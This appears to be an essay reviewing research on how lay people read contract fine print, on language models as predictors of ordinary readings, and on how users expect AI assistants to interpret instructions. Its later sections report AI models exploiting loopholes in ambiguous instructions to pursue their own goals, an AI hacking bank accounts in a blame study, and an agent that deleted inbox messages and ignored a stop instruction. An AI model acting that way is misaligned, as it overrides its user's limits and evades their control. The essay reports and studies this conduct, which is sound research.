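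Difficult language may also be part of the problem, though probably not in most of the contract. Hoffman's *Consumer Contracts are Fairly Readable, Suprisingly Sloppy, and Sometimes Irrelevant* describes research by Arbel which found that consumer contracts are, on average, about as readable as magazine articles. Arbitration clauses are harder to read. By a standard formula, the one in the credit card contract required about 14 years of schooling, even though it was easier than most arbitration clauses.

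Sovern and colleagues also asked about an imaginary contract and spelled out what its "properly-worded" clause said. 43% thought a court was unlikely to throw the clause out and decide the dispute itself, 32% thought it likely and 25% didn't know. On class actions, where the two sets of questions are most alike, the share who answered correctly rose from 12% to 29%. About 150 people got this right only when the question told them what the clause said. The evidence would be stronger if separate groups had answered the two questions, because some people may have taken the second as a hint that their first answer was wrong. Still, the results suggest that many people accept the term once they know about it.

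Many others do not. Just over half of the people who had expected to be able to join a class action under the real contract still expected to when told that the imaginary contract ruled it out. Among those who gave a definite opinion about whether a court would throw out the arbitration clause, 57% thought it unlikely, whereas 84% of lay people expected a court to enforce William's fee. The comparison is rough because the questions and samples were different, but the gap is large.

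Earlier surveys by Eigen, which Sovern and colleagues also describe, support the idea that some people think the right to sue cannot be waived. Eigen asked 37 employees about an arbitration agreement that their company had required them to sign, and nearly a third believed that a court would not enforce the part that stopped them from suing. More than half of 115 business students at a prestigious university thought such a clause unenforceable, so the belief is evidently common among educated people too.

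It is less clear that people care about having a court in particular. Sommers asked people to imagine that an arbitrator had ruled against them because of a mistake about the law, under a clause that made the decision final. She explained what mandatory arbitration was, but 35% still agreed that they could start again in court, and 62% that they could appeal to another arbitrator. Sovern and colleagues had asked nearly the same question but let people choose only one option. More than 40% chose an appeal to other arbitrators, and fewer than 10% chose starting again in court. Many people may expect some way to correct a mistake, whether through a court or another arbitrator.

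Their answers about small claims courts are also hard to reconcile with a firm belief in a right to sue. The credit card contract allowed customers to use these courts, but only 28% said they could, while 30% said they couldn't. Someone who thinks nobody can sign away access to a court should have said yes. Perhaps people think that only a large dispute deserves a court. The wording may also have encouraged this idea, since the question about larger disputes was whether they could go to court "if the amount of the dispute was large enough". But the questions about class actions had no such hint, and about as many people got those wrong.

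People have some reason to believe that a contract can't take away their right to sue. The US Constitution guarantees jury trials in civil cases, though people can waive the right. Before the 1920s, American courts generally let either side back out of an agreement to arbitrate future disputes. Congress has since banned arbitration clauses in home mortgages, so people who say such a clause can't bind them are right about those contracts.

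A person could hold this belief and still be a formalist about most terms. Wilkinson-Ryan describes a common view that contract law is about the form of consent rather than what people consent to. Taken strictly, this view would make an arbitration clause as binding as a fee. But people may think that a signature determines what they owe but not who decides a dispute about it. Anyone who predicts that a court will make William pay already assumes that a court will hear the case.

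The two beliefs may also belong to different people. *The Error Theory of Contract* (2018) points out that people who have one false belief about contract law sometimes lack others. It also mentions the opposite mistake, seen in Mueller's tenants, of thinking that an unlawful lease term is enforceable. Neither Sovern and colleagues nor Sommers asked the same people about both a fee and access to court, so their surveys cannot show how often one person holds both beliefs.

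Customers who believe they can sue may stop believing it once they are in a dispute. Dana might assume she could sue the gym, then give up when it showed her page four, much as people did over the fees in Furth-Matzkin and Sommers's experiments. The injury waivers in Stolle and Slain's study had a similar effect, although about two-thirds of participants could identify the waiver, far more than noticed the arbitration clauses. If customers do give up like this, they overestimate their rights when they sign and may underestimate them when they have a complaint.

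### What experience teaches

Wilkinson-Ryan, Hoffman and Campbell (2024) conclude in *Contracts for Everyone* that people's experience with contracts affects what they think contract law means. They surveyed a representative sample of thousands of Americans about their deals at home, at work and online. They sorted these into "Old World" contracts, such as property deals, large loans and sales of goods; "Real World" contracts, which people have to accept to get by; and "New World" contracts, such as cryptocurrency, gig work and other digital deals. The patterns varied with race, gender, age and wealth.

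This fits the suggestion that gig workers learn not to take terms too literally, and Hoffman's (2016) finding that younger adults think of contract law as unforgiving. It also complicates the idea of an ordinary reader. People who drive for a ride-hailing app might understand its terms differently from people whose main contract is a mortgage, so a court that wanted to know what the terms meant to customers or workers would have to ask the right group. But drivers may also be younger or poorer than homeowners, and could see contracts differently for those reasons.

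People seem to learn very little about arbitration from experience. Nearly everyone in both surveys had agreed to it, mostly without realising. Sovern and colleagues found that people who had been involved in an arbitration did not score reliably better than others, and neither did people who had recently worked for a bank or a mobile phone company. Of the people who said they checked contracts for arbitration clauses and had never agreed to one, at least 85% had. The figure was 87% among people who said they had never agreed to one and didn't check. One person who had agreed to such a clause but denied it added, "please tell me i haven't entered into such a contract".

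Phone customers get a bill every month and soon learn what happens if they pay late. But they can go decades without a dispute serious enough for arbitration, and they hear little about other people's cases because arbitration is usually confidential. They are more likely to get their ideas about how disputes are resolved from the news and television dramas, in which, as Sovern and colleagues observe, people with grievances go to court.

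## Language models as predictors of how ordinary people read contracts

Pepsi once ran a television advertisement that offered prizes, including a fighter jet, in return for points. When a customer tried to claim the jet, a judge dismissed the case, holding that no reasonable person would have taken the advertisement as a genuine offer. Arbel points out that the judge had no way to check how the teenagers Pepsi was targeting had understood it.

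Surveys can show how ordinary people read a contract, but they are slow and expensive. Arbel cites an estimate that each survey the US federal government runs costs $65,000. A language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language, can answer the same question in seconds for a few cents. Researchers have begun to test whether models answer as people would, often by reusing the stories from earlier experiments.

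### Why a model might stand in for a survey

Developers train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Predicting accurately requires learning patterns in how people use words and, Arbel argues, in how they judge each other's behaviour. Common patterns influence the model more than rare ones, so its answers should lean toward majority opinion. That helps in estimating what an ordinary person would think, but it helps less when people are evenly divided, because the model may give one side's answer as if everyone shared it.

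In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Arbel and Hoffman proposed that courts use language models to interpret contracts. They argued that a model could estimate what a term ordinarily means in its context, measure how ambiguous it is and fill gaps in the agreement. On their view, the method only has to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, not perfectly accurate.

In the same year Kevin Newsom, a US federal appeals judge, asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* The case concerned a contractor whose insurance covered landscaping and who had installed an in-ground trampoline. Newsom described this in a concurring opinion, in which a judge agrees with the result but adds separate remarks, so the chatbots' answers did not decide the case. He gave "a pretty firm 'maybe'" to the question of whether models might help to interpret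 legal texts. He reasoned that they can show how ordinary people use words because they learn from text ranging from novels to gossip magazines.

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, doubt this reasoning. They think a model that gives a plausible definition is probably imitating dictionaries and online discussions about language, which contain what people write about words rather than how they use them. If so, Newsom could have learned about as much from a dictionary. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein, in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), add that a model may answer the same question inconsistently, and that even a consistent answer may not measure what people understand. Researchers can test the first objection by rewording questions and the second by comparing a model's answers with a survey.

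### Treating sessions as participants

Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* repeats three experiments on lay judgment, two of them about contracts, with language models in place of people. Such a test can go wrong if a model asked about deception and consent repeats textbook law, or if a model given two versions of a story together produces whatever difference the questioner seems to expect.

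When a program queries a model directly, the model keeps no memory from one session to the next, so Arbel's method treats each session as one participant. Arbel gave each session a persona, such as Mary Alvarez, a 61-year-old Hispanic homeowner with a high school education who leans Democrat, and had the model answer as that person would. In the deception experiment, each session received only one version of the story, chosen at random. The method otherwise works like any vignette experiment. Arbel also ran sessions without personas to see whether the personas made a difference.

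Random assignment works as well with language model sessions as it does with people, but running thousands of sessions with one model is like asking one woman the same question thousands of times and wiping her memory after each answer. A researcher would learn her opinion very precisely, but nothing about her neighbours' opinions. More sessions likewise give a more precise estimate of what the model tends to answer, without showing that people would answer the same way.

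The personas are meant to add the missing variety. Arbel found that they usually brought the models' answers somewhat closer to people's, but cannot rule out that the personas just add random noise.

### The lie about the reward points

One of the experiments Arbel repeated uses a story about Steve, who buys a toy for charity after a salesperson lies either about whether it earns reward points or about whether it is a bicycle. Arbel gave the story to eight models: GPT-5 Chat, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4-Fast, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2, Qwen 3 Max and Mistral Medium. He used 202 personas for each model, which produced 1,616 sessions.

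| Average rating (1 to 7) | People | Models with personas |
|---|---|---|
| How much the lie about the points mattered | 6.31 | 6.41 |
| How much the lie about the toy mattered | 5.46 | 5.00 |
| Consent after the lie about the points | 4.72 | 2.42 |
| Consent after the lie about the toy | 3.68 | 2.08 |

Like people, seven of the eight models rated Steve's consent higher on average after the lie about the points, even though that lie mattered more to him. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose two averages were almost the same. If each model were equally likely to go either way, at least seven of eight would match people only 3.5% of the time. That calculation treats the models as independent, but they probably aren't, because their developers train them on much of the same text.

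The models' ratings of consent were far too low. After the lie about the points, people's average rating was above the middle of the scale, so on balance they thought Steve had consented. The models' average was well below the middle, so using them to predict whether people think Steve consented would have given the wrong answer. The difference between the models' ratings for the two lies was also only a third as large as the difference between people's ratings.

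Arbel suggests that the models rated consent so low because their developers train them to be cautious about it, but calls this speculative. The models may also have been partly repeating the standard legal view that a lie about something important defeats consent.

### What a matching direction can tell us

Random guessing would predict the direction of an effect correctly half the time, because there are only two possible directions. The level, such as the share of people who read a clause a certain way, is much harder to predict by luck. Courts usually need the level. If a judge wants to know whether most gym members would take "the first year of membership" to mean their first year ever, it doesn't help to learn that more of them would do so if the clause were shorter.

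Predicting only the direction of an effect is still useful for some purposes. Arbel gives the example of a regulator who is choosing between two versions of a warning and only has to know which one consumers would notice more. A regulator who wants to know whether a warning raises an average from 3.2 to 3.8 would need more precision than the models offer. In Arbel's remaining experiment, which was about carelessness rather than contracts, people judged someone more harshly for skipping a precaution that most others take. The models' ratings shifted in the same direction, but by almost twice as much.

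Arbel argues that the matching direction is important because a model that merely recited legal doctrine would have given the opposite result. This is only partly true, because lawyers sometimes draw much the same line between essential and material lies. A model could therefore have learned the pattern from legal texts rather than from ordinary people.

### The hidden fee

Arbel also gave the models the story of William and the $2.99 fee hidden in his "no fee" payment plan. All eight models rated enforceability above consent and consent above fairness, as lay people had in the original survey.

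The legally trained people in that survey gave the same order, so the order alone can't show whether a model resembles a consumer or a lawyer. Arbel therefore treated each set of three averages as a point in space and measured whether the model's point was nearer to the consumers' point or the legally trained group's.

Suppose a model's average ratings were 5.5 for enforceability, 4.0 for consent and 2.5 for fairness. In the original survey, the lay averages were 5.65, 4.77 and 3.26, so the model's distance from them is the square root of 0.15² + 0.77² + 0.76², or 1.09. The averages for legally trained respondents were 4.35, 3.51 and 2.79, which gives a distance of 1.28. The model would count as closer to lay people, although its ratings for consent and fairness are closer to those of the legally trained respondents.

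Five of the eight models were closer to lay people, and three (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium) were closer to the legally trained group. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, five or more would be closer to lay people 36% of the time, so this split is weak evidence that models tend to resemble lay people more. Taken together, the models were close to lay people on what a court would do, were about halfway between the two groups on consent, and rated the fee as less fair than lay people did.

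Arbel nevertheless concludes that the models answer more like consumers than like law graduates, which seems too strong. Arbel adds that 23 of the 24 model averages were within one standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary) of the lay average, but people's answers to such questions vary a lot, so the lawyers' averages might well have passed the same test. The article is also inconsistent about who the legally trained people were. The text describes respondents from Harvard and Yale law schools, while a footnote mentions clerks in California courts.

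Personas brought the average model about 0.3 points closer to lay people on each question. Six of the eight models moved closer overall, which could be due to chance.

Arbel's experiment also cannot show whether the models would reproduce lay contract formalism, because it tested only the version with both the clause and the lie. It therefore leaves out the most important part of the research on fine print, in which Furth-Matzkin and Sommers showed that removing the clause changed people's views a great deal, while removing the lie hardly changed them.

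### Whether the models had already seen the answers

Both original studies appeared years before the eight models did, so the training data could have included the stories and results. A model may therefore reproduce those results without being able to predict how people would read other contracts.

Random assignment stops a session from comparing the two versions of Steve's story, but it does not solve this problem, because the published article reports the results for both versions. A model that had learned the article's main finding could give the lie about the points a higher rating without seeing the other version. Arbel acknowledges that some leakage is possible.

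The low consent ratings are some evidence against simple copying, since a model that reproduced the published averages would not have missed them by more than two points. But articles, abstracts and reviews repeat a study's main finding far more often than its exact averages, so a model could easily learn the direction of an effect without learning its size, which is the pattern Arbel found. A stronger test would use new stories and survey people only after the models had answered.

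### Changing the wording of the question

Purushothama and colleagues ran a larger test of whether models read insurance policies as people do. They used 138 short stories about whether a policy covers a loss, which Waldon and colleagues had written for their research on false consensus bias. They compared people's answers with those of OpenAI's GPT-4 and 14 models that anyone can download.

The researchers asked the model about each story in nine ways. In the basic version, they asked whether the policyholder was covered, "yes or no". In others, they reversed the order to "no or yes", asked whether the policyholder was *not* covered, asked whether the model agreed or disagreed with a statement, or offered options A and B.

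Some models' answers hardly varied with the story. On the basic question, six of the 15 models gave the same answer to at least 127 of the 138 stories, including three that did so for all 138. Rewording the question often reversed the others' answers. A model gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and story. For Llama 70B, the largest Meta model tested, changing "agree that he is covered" to "agree that he is not covered" shifted the share of stories it classed as covered by about 45 percentage points.

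This test is harsh in some ways. In one wording, the researchers asked whether the model disagreed that the person was not covered. That would confuse many people too, and the researchers did not try the nine wordings on people. Requiring all nine verdicts to match also makes a fairly stable model look worse than it is. GPT-4 gave the same verdict for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 stories. Still, even without the four most troublesome wordings, the remaining five produced a unanimous verdict only a third of the time.

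A lawyer could exploit this instability by trying one wording after another until a model gave the answer that suited the client, then showing the court only that answer. Arbel would require anyone who uses a model in court to disclose the model, the prompt and the persona, so that the other side could try alternatives.

Jonathan Choi had earlier tested 2,000 rewordings of each of the five contract disputes from *Generative Interpretation* and also found that the answers varied considerably. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) argues that Choi measured how widely the answers spread but not how often the final verdict changed, which is what matters to a court. Purushothama and colleagues partly meet this objection because they count changed verdicts. *Generative Gap Filling* also argues that courts can measure a model's uncertainty to decide when to rely on it, but a model can consistently give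 an answer that most people would reject.

### How closely the answers followed people's

Purushothama and colleagues compared models with people using the probabilities a model assigns to "yes" and "no" before answering. The difference between the two was the model's score for each story, and they checked how well these scores predicted the share of people who thought the policy covered the loss. They report this as R², the proportion of the variation in that share that a straight line through the scores accounts for. An R² of 1 would mean the scores predicted the share perfectly, and 0 would mean they didn't help predict it.

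They also checked how often the scores would pick the answer that most people gave. These are the best four models, each with the wording that suited it best:

| Model | R² | Picked the majority's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 70B, with extra training to follow instructions | 0.52 | 79% |
| Ministral 8B, with the same kind of training | 0.27 | 69% |
| Llama 70B, without it | 0.25 | 69% |
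| Always answering "covered" | | 61% |

The other 11 models had an R² of 0.20 or less. Larger models generally did better.

The table overstates how well the models predict people's answers, since the researchers chose the best wording after seeing the results and used those answers to set the cut-off between yes and no. But about 30 people judged each story, so the human figures are imprecise and even a perfect model would have scored below 1. If opinion is evenly split, a sample of 30 will typically miss the true share by about nine percentage points.

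Some of GPT-4's mistakes were large. In one story, Belinda's insurance covers damage from a sudden flow of water from an internal source. She fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in, the tub cracks, and the paint ruins her walls. GPT-4 strongly favoured covering the damage, but only 17% of people thought the policy covered it.

Waldon and colleagues had already used these stories in 2023, in one of the first tests of this kind. They found that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, overestimated how much people would agree, as people themselves do. Including a few worked examples in the prompt reduced the error.

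### Predicting the majority in real disputes

Martínez reports similar figures but is more optimistic about the models. Martínez tested several of them on the 180 real disputes about plain meaning. GPT-4 chose the reading that most non-lawyers preferred in 140 disputes (78%), almost exactly as often as the courts had. Where people clearly favoured one reading, GPT-4 chose it 83% of the time.

Copying from the training data is less of a worry here, because the data may include the court opinions but probably not the answers to Martínez's new survey. GPT-4 and GPT-4o also usually failed to name the case when asked, and did about as well on the cases they could not name.

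Purushothama and colleagues accept that the two sets of results are compatible, but object that a judge should not trust a tool that is wrong a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when it errs. Martínez replies, in effect, that judges are wrong about as often. Both points are fair. GPT-4 and the courts matched the majority about equally often, so each must have been right in about half of the cases where they disagreed. This suggests that a judge whose answer differs from the model's has reason to doubt that the meaning is plain, but no reason to adopt the model's answer.

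When Martínez put the same yes-or-no question to a model 100 times, it gave the same answer more than 95% of the time on average, even on the setting that varies answers most. People were much more divided. A lawyer who polled a model this way would conclude that nearly everyone agreed, and could miss an ambiguity that ought to count against the company that wrote the clause.

Asking the model to estimate what percentage of non-lawyers would say yes roughly halved the error. Adding between two and 18 worked examples with the real human answers reduced it further. When asked to predict in this way, GPT-4 identified the majority's reading 74% of the time, compared with 56% for lawyers and 63% for non-lawyers. The model overestimated agreement in about a third of cases, while lawyers did so in about 70%. So a model may be more useful for predicting public opinion than for simulating a member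 of the public.

### Tests with newer models

Newer models are not clearly better at predicting how people read contracts. Martínez compared seven OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 to o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. GPT-4 did best. On average, each of the others gave the same answer as 64.6% to 67.6% of non-lawyers. Models from Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek did about as well as OpenAI's. A model that always picked the majority's reading would have matched about 75%.

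Sensitivity to wording seems easier to fix than the mismatch with people's answers. Purushothama and colleagues describe a 2026 follow-up by Petersen and two members of their team, who collected new human answers to stories adapted from the same set and tested GPT-5. With reasoning turned on, GPT-5's answers changed relatively little when the researchers reworded the question, but they still did not follow people's answers closely.

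One reason may be that people often misread contracts. Most homeowners who were shown a policy that clearly covered a fire said it didn't, apparently because they gave "neglect" its everyday meaning instead of the one in the policy. A model that applied the policy's definition correctly would therefore be worse at predicting what those homeowners would say.

Models may also give justice less weight than people do. Katz and Zamir (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals in six vignette experiments where applying a rule conflicted with doing justice. People balanced the two, but when the models were told to follow the law, justice played little part in their decisions or explanations. This could make them poor predictors in cases like the guide dog in the restaurant, where many people excused someone who had plainly broken the wording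 of a rule.

Another recent test covers more models and a wider range of topics, but provides less evidence about wording. In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked 500 people and 26 models what would be reasonable for 25 quantities that the law might judge by that standard. They asked about half of the people what would be ideal instead. A few questions concerned contracts, such as how many days someone may take to accept a business offer that sets no deadline, or how far a $10,000 building job may go over budget. They asked each model every question 20 times.

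The models' answers mostly fell within the range of people's answers, but varied less. This is encouraging for simple estimates, though 13 of the questions came from a 2018 study by Tobia, whose results could have been in the models' training data. As in Arbel's experiments, asking for a number also makes it easier to see when a model is close to people's average answer but doesn't reproduce how much their answers vary.

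Patel and colleagues also found that the models' answers tended to favour companies and the government more than people's did, and were closest to those of white, male, older and more educated participants. They consider these findings suggestive and say more research is needed. If the findings also apply to contracts, a court that used a model to learn how customers understood a form would get an answer that favoured the company that wrote it.

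## What people may expect of an AI that interprets their instructions

Courts might one day use language models to estimate how strangers read a contract, but many people already use them as assistants that plan trips, send emails and buy things. The user is the principal, the person on whose behalf an agent acts. Users' instructions are often short. A user who writes "find me a cheap hotel near the station" has not said what counts as cheap, so the assistant has to guess or ask.

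Researchers have begun to test how people respond when an AI assistant asks them questions, and whom they blame when an AI causes harm. But it seems no experiment has yet had people judge an AI for taking an ordinary, lawful instruction literally when the instruction's purpose was obvious. The best evidence comes from studies of people who take each other's instructions literally in this way. The contract experiments also suggest some answers, but nobody has tested these inferences.

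### How people respond to clarifying questions

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, had 180 people use a chat assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip to New York. Each decision came with three firm requirements. Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, and the other half got a recommendation straight away. Two of every three recommendations broke one requirement. For example, someone who needed a lock installed within a week might say they wanted to install it themselves, and the assistant would recommend a self-install lock that took two weeks to arrive.

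| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing the recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty recommendation unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they checked less. Yet 143 of the 180 participants said they always or often compare options and check details when they use AI.

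People accepted more recommendations after the questions partly because the assistant then recommended what they had said they preferred. The other group got options chosen at random, so they had more reason to ask for changes. The part of the recommendation that contained the mistake was accepted by 66% of people after questions and 57% without them, a difference that could be due to chance.

More worryingly, people in the group that answered questions pointed out the mistake 23% of the time when it concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 37% of the time when it didn't. People may assume the assistant has dealt with anything it asked about. They may also look harder at parts of a plan that don't suit them, and only the topics the assistant had asked about were sure to match their preferences.

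The experiment doesn't show when people want an assistant to ask them questions, because the assistant asked the same number in every task. The researchers also wrote the requests that participants sent, so participants never had to discover that their own words were unclear.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compared an agent that asked for confirmation at points during a task with one that asked only at the end. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred the confirmations during the task and seven preferred the single confirmation at the end. Participants expected fewer interruptions on tasks they thought simple, but were still annoyed when the agent got those tasks wrong.

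Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults about tasks they might hand to an AI agent, from booking travel to managing money. Participants who wanted the AI to do at least some of a task described how it should do so. In 48% of answers, they asked it to carry out the task or produce the finished result, and in 66% they asked for help, suggestions or advice (an answer could count as both). In just 8.8% of answers, they explicitly kept the right to review, approve or overrule what the AI did.

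Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often favour "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work but a person stays involved or has the final say. The 8.8% is weak evidence that people want the final say. But people describing how they want their bills paid may not think to add that the AI should check with them first, just as few people would say this to a human assistant. Asking directly about approval might produce a very different figure.

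People may also expect a capable AI to understand what they leave unsaid. *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) describes research in which people more readily assumed a machine's messages were tailored to them the more capable it seemed. In another experiment it describes, people read less into an ambiguous message when they thought it came from ChatGPT rather than an adult, although they rated ChatGPT's grasp of implied meaning highly. They apparently thought it could cooperate but didn't expect it to. In both cases the machine sent the message, so people might have different expectations when they give the instructions.

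In *Implicature in Interaction* (2025), researchers prompted models to work out what users' instructions implied, and had people rate the relevance and quality of the responses. They conclude that understanding implied meaning improves the fit between users and models. They present this as a test of a prompting method, since the prompts also gave the models other guidance.

### Doing what someone said but not what they wanted

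*Loopholes*, by Bridgers, Ullman and colleagues, studies people who deliberately follow the words of a request while ignoring what the speaker wanted. In one example, a psychologist told a child that it was time to put the tablet down, and the child put it down on the table and went on watching the film.

In experiments, people reliably distinguished using a loophole from both obeying and refusing. Using loopholes is common, and people do it most often with equals or those who have power over them. Participants predicted that others would be most likely to use a loophole when they wanted something different from what the speaker wanted and would face consequences for refusing openly.

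People seem to get into less trouble for using a loophole than for refusing a request. In *Skirting the Sacred*, Parece, Bridgers and colleagues (2023) gave 360 people short stories about requests between adults. In one, Omar's housemate tells him, "Hey, no bouncing balls in the kitchen." Omar either obeys by going outside, refuses by carrying on, or uses a loophole by bouncing the ball in the living room. Participants rated how much trouble he would be in from 0 to 10. Across stories of this kind, loopholes got people into 4.3 points more trouble than obeying, but 1.1 points less than refusing. Participants also thought the speaker would find loopholes funnier.

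Loopholes did not help when the behaviour was immoral. In another story, Finn takes a package from a neighbour's porch and a friend tells him to put it back. He does, then takes a different one. In stories like this, the loophole caused about as much trouble as refusing, and participants did not expect anyone to find it funny.

The researchers then showed 150 other people both responses and asked which would cause more trouble. Their statistical results imply that about 15% chose the loophole in the ordinary stories and 32% in the immoral ones. So even when the act was immoral, most people who could compare the two responses thought open refusal would cause more trouble. In both experiments, participants predicted the speaker's reaction and did not say how much they themselves blamed the listener.

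People can also blame someone who followed the rule. Parece and colleagues report that participants in the 15-country project on text and purpose thought someone who violated a law's purpose but not its text had not broken the law, but still deserved moral blame. A user could likewise agree that an assistant did exactly what they had typed and still be angry with it.

It is less clear whether people would judge an AI as they judge Omar, who plainly knew what his housemate meant. *Loopholes* compares current machines to a bridge, which we wouldn't call lazy for falling down. On this view, a machine that misses the point of an instruction has made an error, even if the error looks like cheating. Preventing such errors is still a major problem for AI safety, whatever the machine intended.

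The comparison with a bridge fits some newer models less well. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025), researchers gave models a goal that conflicted with a user's ambiguous instruction. The stronger models could find the ambiguity and use it to pursue their own goal, and the models that did this reasoned explicitly about the ambiguity and the conflict. Because the researchers supplied the conflicting goal, the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would behave this way. But a user who read that reasoning would have good reason to treat the AI more like Omar than like a bridge.

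### Blame when an AI chooses the means

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, asked people about an AI that hacks bank accounts. They varied how much of the plan came from the user, and just over 50 participants read each version. The table gives average blame on a scale from 0 to 100.

| What the user told the AI to do | Blame for the AI | Blame for the user |
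|---|---|---|
| Make money by hacking bank accounts | 47 | 87 |
| Make money | 74 | 50 |
| Neither (the AI decided to seek money and to hack) | 73 | 49 |

People blamed the AI more when the user asked only for money, although the instruction did not rule out hacking. They seem to have thought that some limits apply even when the user doesn't state them. They blamed the AI at least as much when it chose illegal means to the user's goal as when it also chose the goal.

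This is about the closest the research comes to an AI that follows the letter of an instruction against its evident purpose, but it isn't a close match. Hacking is a crime, so people may have blamed the AI for the crime rather than for misreading the user. A better test would involve something lawful, such as an assistant told to clear an inbox that deletes the unread messages. People also put a fair amount of blame on the user for an innocent request, which suggests that some people expect users to foresee how an AI might carry one out.

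### What the contract experiments suggest

False consensus bias may lead people to give underspecified instructions. If readers of an insurance policy overestimate how many others share their interpretation, someone who writes an instruction with one meaning in mind may not notice that it has another, and so may see no need to add detail. The main weakness of this inference is that the contract experiments tested readers of other people's words, and nobody seems to have checked whether people with a stronger bias write vaguer instructions. Users may instead be brief simply because typing is tedious and they can correct the assistant afterwards.

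Experiments have found that people treat written consent as more binding than spoken consent. This suggests they may also treat a click on a permission prompt as authorising more than they understood when they clicked, and so not object when an AI agent goes further than they wanted.

An experiment on permission prompts shows that people approve a lot of them. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people who didn't work in software supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the tasks it had been given. One group decided whether to approve each action. Another decided only on those that a model had flagged. The third set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing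 information, deleting things and using private information.

When a prompt asked about one of the seven extra actions, the first group approved it 40% of the time, the second 46% and the third 67%. The third group had mostly put off the decision by choosing "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and then approved most of the actions they were asked about. People who had chosen "never" for an action saw no prompt for it, so the people who saw one were probably more permissive. That can't explain the whole difference, because the third group's rules and refusals together blocked only 40% of the extra actions, compared with 60% in the first group. Yan also added people to the third group after random assignment had ended, so the groups may have differed from the start.

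These results are weak support for the inference because the prompts described each action in plain words. People who approved the lounge pass knew what they were approving, and some may have wanted it. In the first group, 88% let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which most travellers would hardly mind. Yan's experiment therefore shows that people approve things they didn't ask for, but not that they feel bound by a click they didn't understand. To test that, researchers could show people a vague prompt, let the agent do something surprising under it, and ask whether the user had authorised that action.

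A third inference is that people may blame themselves for not being clearer when an agent takes their words literally, just as people blamed Kevin for a credit card fee because he hadn't read the contract. Onlookers sometimes reason this way. In *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior* (2025), participants judged situations in which an AI had behaved badly, and in every situation some of them also faulted the person using it. One said that the user "did not give clear parameters on what exactly she was looking for". Others held the programmer responsible.

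But people think they read contracts more carefully than the average consumer does, and they may also think they write clearer instructions. If so, they would blame other users for being vague but blame the AI when their own instructions went wrong. Kevin could also have found the fee by reading the contract, whereas a user cannot look up how the AI will interpret a phrase.

### How an instruction differs from a contract

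*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) proposes, among other things, adapting methods of legal interpretation to guide how AI systems reason. Some of these methods would work poorly for AI because a person instructing an assistant is in a different position from a customer signing a form.

Users write their own instructions to an AI assistant, whereas customers sign contracts that a company has written. If an assistant read unclear instructions against their drafter, as courts do with contracts, it would choose the meaning that suited its user least, which would be absurd. A company can profit from vague wording, but a user gains nothing from being vague to their own assistant. The research on fine print applies more directly to the permission prompts and terms of service that users accept from an AI developer, because there they are agreeing to someone else's words.

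An agent is also meant to serve its principal, not bargain with them. An insurer has its own interests to protect, and may fairly hold a customer to an exclusion the customer dislikes. An assistant has no such interests, so if it knows what the user meant, it has little reason to follow the literal wording instead. This is true only if the assistant serves the user's interests. Wheeler and colleagues asked participants whether an agent might put its provider's business goals ahead of their needs.

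Wording still matters when it limits what an agent may do. Someone who writes "spend no more than $200" probably wants the agent to stay within that limit even if it finds a much better hotel for $220. The limit protects the user from the agent's mistakes about what they would like, which it can't do if the agent may ignore it whenever it thinks it knows better. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but the agent started deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop. People might therefore want an assistant to interpret their goals generously and their limits strictly, though none of these experiments tests this.

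Asking is also much easier for an assistant than for a court. By the time a judge sees a contract, the two sides have fallen out and each has a reason to remember whatever helps its case. An assistant can ask before it acts, when the user has every reason to answer honestly. But answering takes time, and people lose patience. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) describes an assistant trained with impatient simulated users and then tested on real people, who could stop answering at any time and were asked at most 15 questions.

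The differences shrink when an agent makes a deal with somebody else. Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) warns that an agent could fill gaps in its directions and leave its user with obligations they never intended, such as paying to keep a hundred self-heating mugs of matcha tea going at once. The objective theory would tend to favour the seller, who sees only the order. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, an agent can bind its user without anyone overseeing the deal, but the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act may let the user get out of it if they had no chance to prevent or correct an error.

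### One instruction with two meanings

Suppose Leila tells her assistant, "Move my three o'clock with Sam forward an hour." Some people would mean two o'clock and others four. Imagine that 60% of users who write this mean two o'clock and the rest mean four.

Expecting the meeting too late is a worse mistake than expecting it too early. A user who thinks a two o'clock meeting is at four will miss it, and might spend an hour apologising and rearranging. If the meeting is at four and the user expects it at two, they will turn up early, find nobody there and lose perhaps 20 minutes. Either mistake would take up more of the user's time than answering a question, which takes one minute.

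| What the assistant does | Users it fails, out of 100 | Average cost per user |
|---|---|---|
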